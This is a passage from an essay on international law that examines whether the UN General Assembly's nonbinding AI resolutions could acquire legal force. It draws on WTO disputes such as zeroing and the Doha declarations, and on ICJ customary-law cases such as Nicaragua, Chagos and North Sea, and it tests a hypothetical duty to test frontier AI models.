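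Finally, qualifiers limit nearly every commitment. In paragraph 6 the Assembly encourages states to promote safe AI "where appropriate", in line with their national priorities and circumstances, and while they implement their own distinct approaches to regulation. These qualifiers also apply to the passage on testing before deployment, where the listed action is "encouraging effective measures, that promote innovation". The Assembly therefore only encourages governments to encourage testing, where they find it appropriate and in ways that promote innovation. The call in paragraph 5 extends to companies and other stakeholders only "where applicable", a qualifier Mishra left out when reporting the call for the UN's news service.

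"Appropriate" could mean what a reasonable government would find appropriate, or whatever a particular government decides. The International Court of Justice drew a similar distinction in its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. It treated the word "necessary" in a treaty as something for the judges to assess, and contrasted it with a clause about what a state itself "considers necessary". "Where appropriate" alone might therefore leave a court some room to review a government's choice, but adding "in line with their national priorities and circumstances" would leave very little.

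### Zeroing: a vague rule meets a court

The World Trade Organization has decades of experience with vague wording, and for most of that time it had an unusually strong court. Its agreements are binding treaties, and one member can bring a case against another without its consent. A panel rules first, and the losing side may appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal with seven seats. Since the WTO opened in 1995, it has used a reversed consensus rule, under which a report takes effect unless every member present, including the winner, agrees to reject it, so the losing state can't block the ruling.

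The longest fight over vague wording concerned dumping, which means exporting a product for less than it sells for at home. If dumping harms their own industry, governments may charge an extra duty to offset it, up to the price difference, called the dumping margin. The dispute was about how to calculate that margin when only some export sales are below the home price.

Suppose a steel pipe sells for $100 at home, and the exporter sells three abroad for $80, $110 and $110. The average export price is also $100, so there is no dumping. Under a method called zeroing, an official compares each sale separately with the home price. The first sale is $20 below it. The other two are each $10 above it, but the official counts them as zero instead of minus $10. The total is then $20 of dumping on $300 of exports, a margin of about 6.7 percent, and the importer owes duty.

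The WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement does not mention zeroing. It refers to "all comparable export transactions" when it describes how officials may compare average prices. The United States and the European Union both used zeroing before and after the negotiations that produced the agreement, and the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) cited this in its 2020 report on the Appellate Body as proof that nobody had agreed to ban it. USTR argued more generally that a gap in a treaty may show the limit of what negotiators could agree on, and that WTO judges have no mandate to fill it.

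The American negotiators thought Article 17.6(ii) protected them. Where a provision "admits of more than one permissible interpretation", the article requires panels to accept a national measure that rests on any of these interpretations. According to USTR, this clause was key to acceptance of the rest of the agreement. In effect, the negotiators had left the text open and instructed panels to respect different readings of it.

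The Appellate Body nonetheless concluded that the text had one correct reading. It ruled against zeroing in a European case about bed linen in 2001, and against the United States over Canadian softwood lumber in 2004. It reasoned that dumping concerns an exporter's product as a whole, so officials must count the expensive sales along with the cheap ones. In later cases it extended the ban on zeroing to other methods of comparison. USTR objected that the phrase "product as a whole" appears nowhere in the agreement and that the judges' reasoning changed from case to case. It counted five panels that had disagreed with the Appellate Body on zeroing.

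Outside opinion was mixed. Prusa and Vermulst (2009) found that the Appellate Body had overreached on some points in its 2007 report on a case brought by Japan. They accepted that zeroing was unlawful when officials review existing duties, but would have based this on a different article. In a separate opinion in 2009, one Appellate Body member acknowledged arguments of substance on both sides but held that in adjudication "there must be an end to every great debate" (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, *The End of the Zeroing Debate?*, 2009).

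The United States agreed in 2012 to stop zeroing in most proceedings, after the EU and Japan had threatened retaliation. But it did not accept the tribunal's authority to decide the question. Members appoint Appellate Body judges by ordinary consensus, so the United States could also respond by blocking appointments on its own.

*The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* (Hart and Murrill, 2021), a report for the US Congress, traces how the United States used this power. In 2011 the Obama administration declined to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, the American member. In 2016 it blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean, but WTO members later filled his seat. The Trump administration then blocked every appointment as terms ran out, and on 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body no longer had the three members it needs to hear an appeal. The Biden administration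 continued to block appointments. *Breaking the Impasse of Appointing Members of the WTO Appellate Body* records that in 2024 the American representative said the United States did not see a standing tribunal as the only way to settle disputes.

A country that loses before a WTO panel can now appeal to a tribunal with no judges, which keeps the panel's ruling from taking effect unless the two sides have agreed otherwise. The EU and several other members set up a substitute appeals system among themselves, but the United States has not joined it.

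Besides zeroing, the American complaints concerned subsidies, missed deadlines and the weight the judges gave to their own precedents, and Hart and Murrill note that other members shared some of these concerns. They also report the defence that WTO texts are often ambiguous and any judge has to choose a reading. WTO members could have chosen the reading themselves, because Article IX:2 of the WTO's founding agreement lets three-quarters of them adopt a binding interpretation over the objections of the rest. *Arrested Norm Development* finds that they have never done so in the organisation's 30 years, and argues that their inaction left the judges to develop the law, which eventually provoked the American veto.

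The old disagreement about what the text says on zeroing has partly reopened. *United States—Anti-Dumping Measures Applying Differential Pricing Methodology to Softwood Lumber*, a case note, describes an April 2019 panel that departed from the Appellate Body's rulings and allowed zeroing under one method of comparison. Canada appealed, but the Appellate Body stopped working before it could hear the case, leaving the disagreement unresolved.

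### Clove cigarettes: a consensus decision gives a vague term a number

Judges can also use a later consensus text to interpret vague treaty wording. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to allow a "reasonable interval" between publishing a product rule and enforcing it, so that foreign producers can adapt. In November 2001, ministers in Doha decided that the phrase "shall be understood to mean normally a period of not less than 6 months". They adopted the decision by consensus, without the formal recommendation that a binding interpretation under Article IX:2 requires.

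In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes with most flavours other than menthol, and the ban took effect three months after the law was signed. Indonesia, the main supplier of clove cigarettes, brought a case. In its 2012 report, the Appellate Body accepted that the Doha decision was not an Article IX:2 interpretation, but treated it as a subsequent agreement, meaning a later agreement between the parties about what their treaty means. It reasoned that the decision came after the treaty, concerned a specific provision, and used words that could not be a mere recommendation. It therefore found that three months was too short.

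The United States had warned the judges against what it called "stealth" interpretation, which would bind members without their knowledge or intent. Panels soon extended the judges' approach to other consensus decisions. In its 2020 report, USTR said that governments may hesitate to agree to any document if a court might later give it more force than they intended. If this worry is common, it also affects UN texts. The American objection to the 2025 resolution on military AI was similar, since it was about where nonbinding talks might lead.

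The Doha decision set a number for one phrase in one binding treaty. The safety phrases in resolution 78/265 contain no such number and do not interpret any particular treaty article, so a state could not rely on "undue risks" before a judge as Indonesia relied on "6 months".

### Medicines: a declaration that became a treaty amendment

The same Doha meeting produced the clearest case of a nonbinding WTO text turning into treaty law. The dispute was over whether TRIPS, the WTO agreement on intellectual property, prevented poor countries from buying cheap copies of patented drugs during the HIV/AIDS epidemic. Developing countries wanted ministers to state that nothing in TRIPS shall prevent measures to protect public health. The United States and other countries with large drug companies resisted. Ministers settled on saying that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" such measures. "Does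 not" suggests that the law already allows them, while "should not" sounds more like a wish.

The Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health also dealt with a specific legal problem. TRIPS let a government license a local company to copy a patented drug without the patent owner's consent, but mainly for the domestic market. A country with no drug industry had no local company to license, and foreign factories could not legally produce mainly for export under such a licence. In paragraph 6, ministers recognised the difficulty and told the WTO's TRIPS Council to find a solution before the end of 2002.

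Members missed the deadline because the United States alone rejected a compromise that December, mainly over which diseases it would cover. In August 2003 they agreed on a waiver that lifted the export restriction under certain conditions. In December 2005 they adopted a similar permanent amendment, which two-thirds of members had to accept. It entered into force in January 2017, more than fifteen years after the declaration.

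The part of the declaration that became treaty law had a defined problem, a responsible body and a deadline. The open sentence on public health didn't become treaty law, but it still influenced judges. In 2018, a panel hearing complaints about Australia's plain tobacco packaging treated the declaration as a subsequent agreement on how to interpret TRIPS. On appeal in 2020, the Appellate Body saw no error in the panel's reliance on the declaration but avoided ruling on its legal status.

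Even the precise part had little practical effect at first. By the time the amendment took effect, the system had been used for only one arrangement, in which the Canadian company Apotex sent HIV drugs to Rwanda.

### Electronic duties: 28 years without becoming permanent

Another WTO commitment never became permanent, although members renewed it for almost three decades. In 1998, ministers declared that members would continue their practice of not charging customs duties on "electronic transmissions", but they did not define the term. Exporters of films, music and software took it to cover the content that people download. Indonesia and some other developing countries argued that it covered only the transmission itself, which would leave them free to tax the content. In 2018, Indonesia created customs categories for digital goods, with the duty set at zero.

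Because the moratorium was temporary, members could postpone the question, and for years they renewed it with little argument. Later, according to WITA's *The WTO Limps Out of MC14*, some members came to see it as a useful "hostage" in other negotiations, and each renewal became a tense last-minute deal. Digital Watch reports that ministers renewed it for the last time in March 2024, until their next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first.

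The WTO's ministerial conference met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. The United States at first demanded a permanent ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, then offered to extend the existing moratorium for longer than the usual two years. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) says that 164 members agreed to extend it to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension. World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) reports that the moratorium expired on 30 March, for the first time since 1998.

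Kanth's (2026) *WTO: US & allies revive plurilateral E-com moratorium amid deadlock* reports that Turkey later dropped its objection, leaving Brazil as the only holdout, insisting on two years. Members tried again at the WTO's General Council in May and failed. USTR said there that other things would lapse too, including the WTO's work programme on e-commerce. The Council met again on 5 and 6 October 2026 but took no decision on the moratorium, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

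The United States and its partners have continued without the others. In May, 19 members promised not to charge each other these duties, and by 1 September the group had grown to 25, counting the EU as one. Under their text, an electronic transmission "includes the content of the transmission", which settles for the group a question the full membership had left open for 28 years.

A smaller agreement does not easily become a WTO agreement either. A separate agreement on electronic commerce has 67 participants, but members can add it to the WTO's rulebook only by consensus. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026) reports that the proposal to add it is still blocked. At the October meeting, the United States disputed the director-general's authority to hold the agreement's official papers, and the EU defended her.

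The practical effect so far may be small. According to IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026), countries are unlikely to start charging duties immediately because doing so is hard. But the commitment has ended. Each renewal had an end date, so it was hard to argue that members felt bound beyond it. A UN text on AI with no end date avoids that weakness, although states can still let its content fade by ignoring it.

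### What ambiguity buys, and what it hides

The main argument for vague wording is that governments often could not agree without it. According to USTR's own account, the anti-dumping text had to cover very different national systems and long-standing disputes over method. Without the vague passages, there might have been no anti-dumping agreement. The Doha health declaration gave poor countries a text to cite in 2001 and a mandate that eventually led to an amendment.

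So far, agreement on AI has mostly produced a shared vocabulary. Countries with very different laws have accepted UN texts containing a phrase from an American executive order, and the phrase has outlasted the order. Officials from those countries can at least discuss testing, risk and oversight in the same terms.

A shared vocabulary can make governments seem to agree more than they do. At the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, speakers for the EU, Australia and Uruguay said that AI should be grounded in international human rights law. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, or in the statements of Japan and Turkey. Yet none of these countries had objected when the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, which refers to human rights repeatedly.

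Governments may leave a subject they support out of a short speech, so the omission is weak evidence about any one country's position. Japan, for example, co-sponsored the resolution. But the pattern suggests that governments differ over how much weight to give human rights, and paragraph 5, which has the resolution's strongest safety wording, depends entirely on human rights. The same analysis found more agreement on access to AI technology, and very little in the statements about which forum should stop AI from endangering peace or security.

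At the WTO, a binding treaty and a court eventually exposed such differences in interpretation. The judges chose one, the losing side had to change its practice or face retaliation, and the dispute shifted from the treaty's wording to the court. No court can hear a case for breach of the UN's AI texts, such as resolution 78/265.

Even if the wording of a UN text on AI came to bind states, the International Court of Justice can hear a case between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States ended its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China has none. The General Assembly can vote to ask the Court for an advisory opinion, but the opinion does not bind the states concerned.

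Vague wording is safer to accept in a nonbinding text because a government that agrees to "undue risks" doesn't have to worry that a tribunal will interpret the phrase against it ten years later, as happened to the United States with anti-dumping rules. Governments are also under no pressure to agree on a meaning, since each can keep its own reading indefinitely without losing anything.

For now, each state interprets the AI texts for itself. The scientific panel has no authority to define the Assembly's terms, but it may influence how governments read them if its reports describe particular risks in enough detail that governments find it hard to call those risks acceptable. The next chance for states to define the terms together is the second Dialogue, in May 2027.

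## How a resolution can become evidence of customary law

A court could use resolution 78/265 as evidence of customary law, even though no court can hear a case for breach of the resolution itself. A government relying on it would argue that states already followed a rule and accepted it as law before the General Assembly wrote it into the resolution, or that the text later led them to do so. If the argument succeeded, the rule would bind every state that had not objected in time, including states that never join an AI treaty.

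The standard guide to such arguments is the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). The UN General Assembly elects the Commission's 34 lawyers to clarify and develop international law, and it welcomed the sixteen conclusions the same year. The conclusions are also nonbinding, but they draw on court decisions going back to 1900, and the commentaries explain how to weigh each kind of evidence.

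### The two elements

Under conclusion 2, a customary rule exists only if there is a general practice and states accept that practice as law. The International Law Commission requires a separate inquiry into each element, because neither follows from the other. A practice is only a usage if states feel free to abandon it, and a belief about the law is "mere aspiration" if no practice supports it.

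Practice means what states do through any branch of government, including passing laws, deciding cases, running police operations and protesting to other governments. Physical acts, statements and deliberate inaction all count. Other states must know about the conduct, so a secret programme does not count until they learn of it. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but no fixed number of states or minimum period is required.

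The practice of specially affected states carries particular weight. The Commission says a rule on navigation cannot be identified without considering coastal states and the states whose flags the ships fly. For a rule on foreign investment, the countries that send and receive the capital must be considered. The Commission adds that "specially affected" does not refer to a state's power.

Under conclusion 4, corporate conduct does not count as practice, however uniform it is. It can prompt or record the practice of states, but it matters only to the extent that states endorse or react to it. The rule excludes much of the available evidence on AI, since companies do much of the safety work themselves.

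Acceptance as law is harder to prove because it concerns a government's reasons. The clearest evidence is a public statement that the law requires or forbids something. Conduct that disadvantages a state is also stronger evidence than conduct that suits it. Acts done out of courtesy, convenience or political calculation don't count. Obeying a treaty doesn't count either, since a state that has joined one may only be keeping its promise. The American scholar Richard Baxter noted that the more states join a treaty, the fewer remain outside it whose behaviour could show that its rules bind everyone.

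### What a resolution can prove

Under Conclusion 12, a resolution "cannot, of itself, create a rule of customary international law". It may provide evidence that a rule exists, or help one develop by giving governments a text to base their practice on. A provision in a resolution reflects custom only if it matches a general practice that states accept as law.

Judges start with a resolution's wording. In 1946 the General Assembly affirmed that genocide "is a crime under international law", which reads as a statement of existing law. When the Assembly only encourages or invites states to act, it makes no claim about existing law. States can also expressly rule out treating a resolution as evidence of custom. In a 2013 resolution on Somalia, the Security Council stressed that its text "shall not be considered as establishing customary international law".

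Judges then look at how states adopted the text. Michael Wood, the Commission member who prepared its first drafts, quoted the legal scholars Alan Boyle and Christine Chinkin on this point in his third report, published in 2015. They think a resolution adopted by consensus or unanimously carries more weight than one adopted by a two-thirds majority. They also warn that opposition from a few states can leave a resolution with little effect if those states are the most affected. In their view, even consensus means less when governments seriously qualify it in their statements, or when it "simply papers over an agreement to disagree".

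In its final commentary, the International Law Commission still cautions that governments support resolutions for political reasons as well as legal ones, so a judge has to look for signs that they meant to acknowledge a legal rule. Negative votes, abstentions and dissociation from a consensus are evidence that they did not. An explanation of position can also weaken a resolution's value as evidence in court.

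In 1986 the International Court of Justice accepted as custom part of the definition of aggression that the Assembly had adopted without a vote in 1974. But in 2012 the appeal judges of the Cambodian tribunal for Khmer Rouge crimes said they would need more evidence than the Assembly's 1975 declaration on torture, also adopted without a vote, to find that its definition of torture was custom at the time.

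### Silence and persistent objection

States can join a consensus by not objecting. Under conclusion 10 of the International Law Commission's conclusions on customary international law, a state's failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that it accepts the practice as law, but only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. The state must have known of the practice and had time to respond, and usually the practice must also have affected its rights or interests.

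The International Court of Justice applied this reasoning in the *Fisheries* case of 1951. Norway had long drawn its fishing limits in a way that closed large areas to foreign boats. Britain had a strong interest in those waters but did not contest the method for more than sixty years. The Court treated the toleration of Britain and other states as evidence that they had not considered the method unlawful.

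Silence when a resolution is adopted differs from silence about a practice, because the resolution is only a text and there may not yet be any practice to object to. A government that disagrees has good reason to say so when the Assembly declares that international law forbids something, but when the Assembly only encourages something, a government that sees no legal duty has no legal claim to correct. The lack of objections to the testing language in resolution 78/265 therefore shows very little about the law.

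A state that objects can sometimes escape a rule that binds other states. Under Conclusion 15, it must object clearly while the rule is still forming, make the objection known to other states, and repeat it when silence would suggest that it had given up. In the *Fisheries* case, the Court said that a ten-mile limit on the width of enclosed bays could not apply to Norway in any event, because Norway had always opposed it.

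Persistent objector status is hard to keep. The International Law Commission recalls that some states opposed a territorial sea of twelve miles, then dropped their objections as part of the wider bargain on the law of the sea. An objection can also fail because it is unclear. Argentina's 2025 dissociation from anything contrary to its foreign policy would probably fail for this reason, since no other government could tell which rule it was rejecting.

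### How the Court has weighed treaties and resolutions

The main test for whether a written provision has become custom comes from a dispute between West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands over how to divide the bed of the North Sea. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted boundaries at an equal distance from the neighbouring coasts, which would have left West Germany with a small share because its coast curves inward. A 1958 convention provided for such lines, but West Germany had never ratified it, so Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the equidistance method had become custom.

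In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969), the Court rejected the argument that a treaty's equidistance provision had become custom. A treaty provision can generate custom only if it has a "fundamentally norm-creating character", meaning it could serve as a general rule of law. The equidistance provision poorly met this test because the convention required states to settle their boundary by agreement first, made an exception for undefined "special circumstances", and allowed states to opt out through reservations.

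The Court also looked for extensive and virtually uniform practice, including that of specially affected states. The judges did not think a customary rule was ruled out just because the convention had been in force for less than five years. But more than half of the states whose boundaries the two countries cited had joined the convention or soon would, so they might only have been following a treaty. Lawyers now ask the same questions about resolutions.

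General Assembly resolutions helped Nicaragua win *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). Nicaragua complained that the United States had mined its harbours and armed rebels against its government. A condition in the American acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction kept the judges from applying the UN Charter directly, so they had to decide whether customary law also banned the use of force. As evidence that states accepted the ban as law, they relied heavily on the Friendly Relations Declaration, which the Assembly had adopted by consensus in 1970. They reasoned that a state's consent to such a text could show that it accepted the rules in it, though a court should draw that inference "with all due caution".

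The judgment shows that a state's explanation of its vote can matter a great deal, but can easily lose its effect if the state does not repeat it for a later text. The United States had described a 1965 declaration against intervention as "only a statement of political intention and not a formulation of law". The judges pointed out that a 1970 declaration repeated the main content of the earlier one, and that the United States had made no similar statement that time.

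The Court added that two states' shared view of a rule's content is not enough, because practice must confirm it. Wars and interventions had been common since 1945, but the judges held that practice need not be perfect. A state that breaks a rule but defends itself by claiming an exception confirms the rule. Still, Roberto Ago, a judge who agreed with much of the outcome, doubted that acceptance of UN declarations could be conclusive proof of custom. His doubt is reasonable, since the Court examined resolutions in much more detail than the conduct of armies.

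Ten years later, a longer series of resolutions failed to establish a customary rule. In 1961 the Assembly had declared the use of nuclear weapons contrary to the UN Charter, by 55 votes to 20 with 26 abstentions, and later resolutions repeated the point year after year. When the Assembly asked for an advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice (1996) found a "nascent" acceptance as law but also "still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence". Several of the resolutions had drawn many negative votes and abstentions. Nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but governments disagreed deeply about whether this was because of the law or because the occasion had not arisen. By eleven votes to three, the judges concluded that custom and treaties contained no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons as such.

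The wording of the 1961 resolution was also a problem. The Assembly had argued from general rules, such as the protection of civilians, that using nuclear weapons was unlawful. The Court observed that if a specific customary ban had already existed, the Assembly could simply have referred to it.

The International Court of Justice's *Separation of the Chagos* (2019) is the clearest example of a resolution serving as evidence of customary law. In 1965 Britain detached the Chagos Archipelago from its colony of Mauritius, which became independent three years later. The Court had to decide whether colonial peoples already had a customary right to self-determination that protected their whole territory. It relied on resolution 1514, a declaration against colonialism that the General Assembly adopted in December 1960 by 89 votes to none, with 9 abstentions.

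The judges called the resolution a recommendation in form but declaratory in character. It stated directly, "All peoples have the right to self-determination." Practice supported the resolution, since 18 countries gained independence in 1960 and the peoples of 28 more territories did so later in the decade. The Court also used the 1970 declaration as confirmation. It knew of no case after 1960 in which a UN body had accepted detaching part of a colony to keep that part under colonial rule.

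Only months earlier, the Commission had written that resolutions with negative votes or abstentions were unlikely to reflect custom. Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal and Spain, all among the states the rule affected most, had abstained on resolution 1514. The Court could discount their abstentions because no state taking part in the vote had disputed the right itself, and some had objected only that it would take time to carry out. The recorded vote and explanations gave the judges more evidence of governments' views than they would have had if the same governments had silently let the resolution pass.

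### The "instant custom" argument

In 1965 the international lawyer Bin Cheng, writing about the Assembly's early resolutions on outer space, argued that customary law does not require state practice. He reasoned that because states both make international law and are subject to it, their shared acceptance of a rule as law is enough to create it. Practice is useful evidence of that acceptance, but not the only kind. If a resolution showed that states already regarded a rule as binding, the rule could exist from that day. Cheng called this "instant" customary law.

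He did not think the Assembly had used this route, and concluded that its space resolutions did not bind UN members. The principles in one of them, from 1963, did later go into a treaty, though. Lee and Freeland (2003), in *The Crystallisation of General Assembly Space Declarations into Customary International Law*, describe the exact nature and effect of the Assembly's space declarations as still somewhat controversial.

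The International Law Commission rejects Cheng's theory. Custom can form quickly, but some time must pass for a general practice to emerge, and neither states nor courts have adopted theories that require only one of the two elements. Stephen Schwebel, later the Court's president, objected that the Assembly has no legislative power, so it cannot make or unmake law by declaring it, even unanimously and repeatedly. Cheng's defenders can answer that the states make the law and the Assembly is only where they meet. But delegates usually have no authority to commit their states to legal obligations, and they often vote for a text because they believe it isn't binding.

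A better argument for Cheng is that courts sometimes come close to doing what he described. Because statements count as practice, the same speech or vote can be evidence for both elements, even though the Commission requires a separate inquiry into each. Giorgio Gaja, another member of the Court, remarked in 2012 that the Court often relies on an authoritative text instead of thoroughly analyzing what states think. In *Chagos*, though, the judges could point to dozens of newly independent countries. In its judgments, the Court has never based a new rule on a resolution that states generally ignored.

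Space law also shows that early declarations do not guarantee binding custom. According to Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, efforts to generate customary space law have failed to produce a single, coherent set of norms that states widely accept as binding. AI has a much shorter record, and the UN texts on it contain far less language that reads as law.

### First test: "refrain from or cease"

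The strongest sentence in resolution 78/265, and the first to test, is in paragraph 5. There the Assembly calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights.

The words "refrain" and "cease" describe definite conduct, so the first half could serve as a general rule. But "calls upon" is the wording of a recommendation. Elsewhere in the resolution, as Mishra reported, the Assembly affirmed that the rights people have offline "must also be protected online", including throughout the life cycle of AI systems. That wording is closer to a statement of law, but it concerns rights that people already have.

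**Whose practice counts.** Governments use AI in policing, border control and welfare, so many states could apply this rule. The United States and China are specially affected because they use AI and are home to major suppliers, but many other countries are specially affected too. Under a prohibition, practice consists of not doing something, and it counts only if the restraint is deliberate. If a government has never considered buying a social scoring system, the fact that it doesn't use one is not evidence of practice.

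The EU comes closest to the rule. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned several uses of AI, including some forms of social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. Other governments have mostly regulated such tools. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal found that a Welsh police force had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because its rules left officers too much discretion, but the court did not rule out all police use. China's 2025 national rules on facial recognition limit its use without banning it. In 2019 San Francisco banned its own agencies from using the technology, but a city's practice weighs less than a central government's, and American federal agencies have continued to use it.

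**Acceptance as law.** Governments that stop using a system for human rights reasons usually cite national law or a treaty. The Welsh case was decided under the European Convention on Human Rights, and EU countries follow the AI Act because EU law requires it. Baxter's problem applies here because most states have joined the main human rights treaties. China has never ratified the UN covenant on civil and political rights, so its conduct is unusually valuable evidence on those rights.

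No state objected to paragraph 5 when the Assembly adopted it. This adds little evidence of customary law, because a government could support a call to stop using such systems without thinking that the call stated a legal duty. The United States has complained since 2025 about a UN role in governing AI, but it has not mentioned the paragraph in those complaints, so they would hardly count as a persistent objection to it.

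The two halves of the sentence fail for different reasons. The first half needs no new custom, because a government that runs a system in breach of its human rights obligations already violates international law, whether those obligations come from treaty or custom. The Assembly was applying general law to a particular technology, as it did in the 1961 nuclear resolution. States have taken the same approach to military AI. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025) finds a prevailing consensus that existing law, including the UN Charter and the law of war, continues to govern it. Resolution 79/239, the 2024 text on military AI that the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) follows, opens by affirming that international law applies "to matters governed by it", which confirms that existing rules apply to AI but leaves open what they require.

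The "undue risks" half would add something new to the law, but it lacks both elements of custom. Governments do not follow a common standard of undue risk, and they have not described one as a legal duty. The best evidence of a change would be a government withdrawing a risky system and saying that international law required it to, or objecting to another state's system as unlawful before it had harmed anyone. A later resolution affirming that international law forbids such systems would help to prove that states accept the rule as law, especially if they adopted it without qualifying statements. Judges would still have to find that states followed the rule in practice, because the resolution would not prove that by itself.

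### Second test: a duty to test frontier models

I wrote the second sentence as a drafter might, and no UN text contains it: "States shall require developers to test frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them."

 Dangerous capabilities here means abilities such as helping someone to build a biological weapon or to attack computer networks.

The wording would do well under the 1969 test if the drafters defined "frontier" and "dangerous", because it states an obligation and applies to every government in the same way. Adding "where appropriate" would weaken it, much as the undefined "special circumstances" weakened the equidistance provision.

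Companies do most testing of this kind. Leading developers test their models before release and publish some of the results, and in 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to assess severe risks from their frontier models. This testing is not state practice, but it becomes relevant when a government requires it or gives companies official guidance, which the International Law Commission lists as a form of state conduct. Tests by government institutes also count if other states know about them. But the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the American institute in 2024 were voluntary, which suggests that the government did not think the law required it to insist on testing.

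The best evidence again comes from the EU. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The International Law Commission treats the EU's practice as equivalent to that of its member states where they have given it exclusive powers, and in any case the Act applies in all 27. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest systems to assess and reduce risks.

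China has required security assessments since 2023 for public chatbots that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Precedents count only when they deal with the same or a similar issue, and these assessments mainly concern prohibited content, such as criticism of the government. They are therefore poor evidence of a duty to find out whether a chatbot can help design a pathogen.

American practice is inconsistent. President Trump revoked Biden's order on safety test results in 2025. California passed a law that year requiring large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Under conclusion 7, such inconsistency can reduce the weight of a country's practice, and the central government's practice usually carries more weight than that of its constituent states.

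Both the United States and China are specially affected by this rule, because their companies build most frontier models. Importing countries can claim the same status, as countries that receive investment do, and a model that made a pandemic more likely would affect every country. The two main producers would still be specially affected. This status doesn't amount to a veto for powerful states, since a small country that was home to a leading developer would also have it.

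State practice is therefore insufficient to establish a custom, and acceptance as law is almost entirely missing. The EU presents its requirements as rules for its own market, and no government appears to have claimed that customary law already requires states to make developers test their models.

American objections so far have been to UN control over AI, and they don't clearly reject a duty to test. To be exempt as a persistent objector, the United States would need to object to that duty more specifically, and it still has time because the rule has not formed. But the exemption would matter only if a rule formed without American support. The Commission distinguishes a lone objector from opposition broad enough to prevent a rule from forming. Steady opposition from both the United States and China would almost certainly prevent a rule on frontier testing.

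States' future silence could be stronger evidence of acceptance than their past silence. If the EU fined an American company for releasing an untested AI model, and said that international law required such tests everywhere, the United States would have an obvious reason to reply. If it repeatedly left such claims unanswered, that would be some evidence that it accepted the duty. It could settle the question by stating that no such duty existed, but not by protesting only that the fine was unfair to American business.

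The result would change if the United States and China both required these tests by law, applied the requirement to their own leading companies, and described it as an obligation to other states. Holding back a profitable model would be especially good evidence, because the government would be giving something up. So would a formal complaint that another state had broken international law by allowing an untested release. The change could happen within a few years, since customary law has no minimum period for a rule to form.

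A smaller group of states could also develop a rule that binds only its members. Under conclusion 16, such particular custom usually arises within a region, but it can also arise among states that share an activity, and the Court has accepted that two states are enough. The countries where companies build frontier models could form such a group. The test is stricter than for general custom because every member must accept the practice as law, so the United States and China would still have to consent.

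## How a nonbinding text can change the meaning of duties states already have

A nonbinding text can gain legal effect without any new rule forming if judges use it to decide what an existing duty requires. Many treaty duties are broad, such as the duty to protect the right to life by law under the UN covenant on civil and political rights, which dates from 1966 and does not mention AI. Someone still has to decide what that duty requires when a company is about to release a model that could help a customer build a biological weapon, and a UN text on AI could influence the decision. The government would not have to accept a new obligation, because it accepted the broad one when it ratified the covenant.

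### Later agreements between a treaty's parties

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out the rules for interpreting treaties. Under Article 31, interpreters give words their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. Article 31(3) adds that they must take into account any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means, any later practice that establishes such an agreement, and any relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties. The United States never ratified the Convention, but the same rules on interpretation bind it as customary international law.

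A nonbinding text counts under Article 31(3) only if it embodies an agreement or forms part of a practice that shows one. The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019) reproduces the International Law Commission's thirteen conclusions from 2018 on when this happens. Under conclusion 10, the parties need a common understanding that they know of and accept, but the agreement need not be binding. The agreement's weight depends partly on how clear and specific it is. It can narrow the choices that a treaty leaves to governments, although the Commission presumes that the parties mean to interpret their treaty, not to amend it.

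That presumption can apply even when an agreement replaces a word in the treaty's text. The treaty that planned Europe's single currency called it the "ecu". In 1995 the fifteen EU governments, meeting in Madrid, agreed to call it the euro and described their decision as the "agreed and definitive interpretation" of the treaty. The International Law Commission notes in its commentary that legal scholars have regarded this decision as a subsequent agreement.

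Conclusion 11 deals with conferences where the parties to a treaty meet to review or carry it out. A decision there counts as a subsequent agreement so far as it expresses "agreement in substance" about the treaty's meaning, whatever the procedure, expressly including adoption by consensus. But consensus does not by itself prove agreement in substance. In 2010 the chair of the UN climate conference in Cancún declared consensus despite Bolivia's objection. Under the Commission's commentary, a decision that does not reflect agreement in substance among all the parties is not a subsequent agreement, although interpreters may still use it as a supplementary aid.

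Even real agreement does not make the decision binding. In 2011, governments discussing ocean fertilisation (adding nutrients to seawater so that it absorbs more carbon) asked lawyers at the UN's shipping agency about using a resolution to interpret a treaty. The lawyers advised that the resolution could count as a subsequent agreement but that consensus would not make it binding on every party. The Commission criticised part of their reasoning but accepted their conclusion. Judges must give such a decision appropriate weight, as WTO judges did with the six-month interval in the clove cigarettes case, but they may still conclude that other evidence outweighs it.

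### The whaling case

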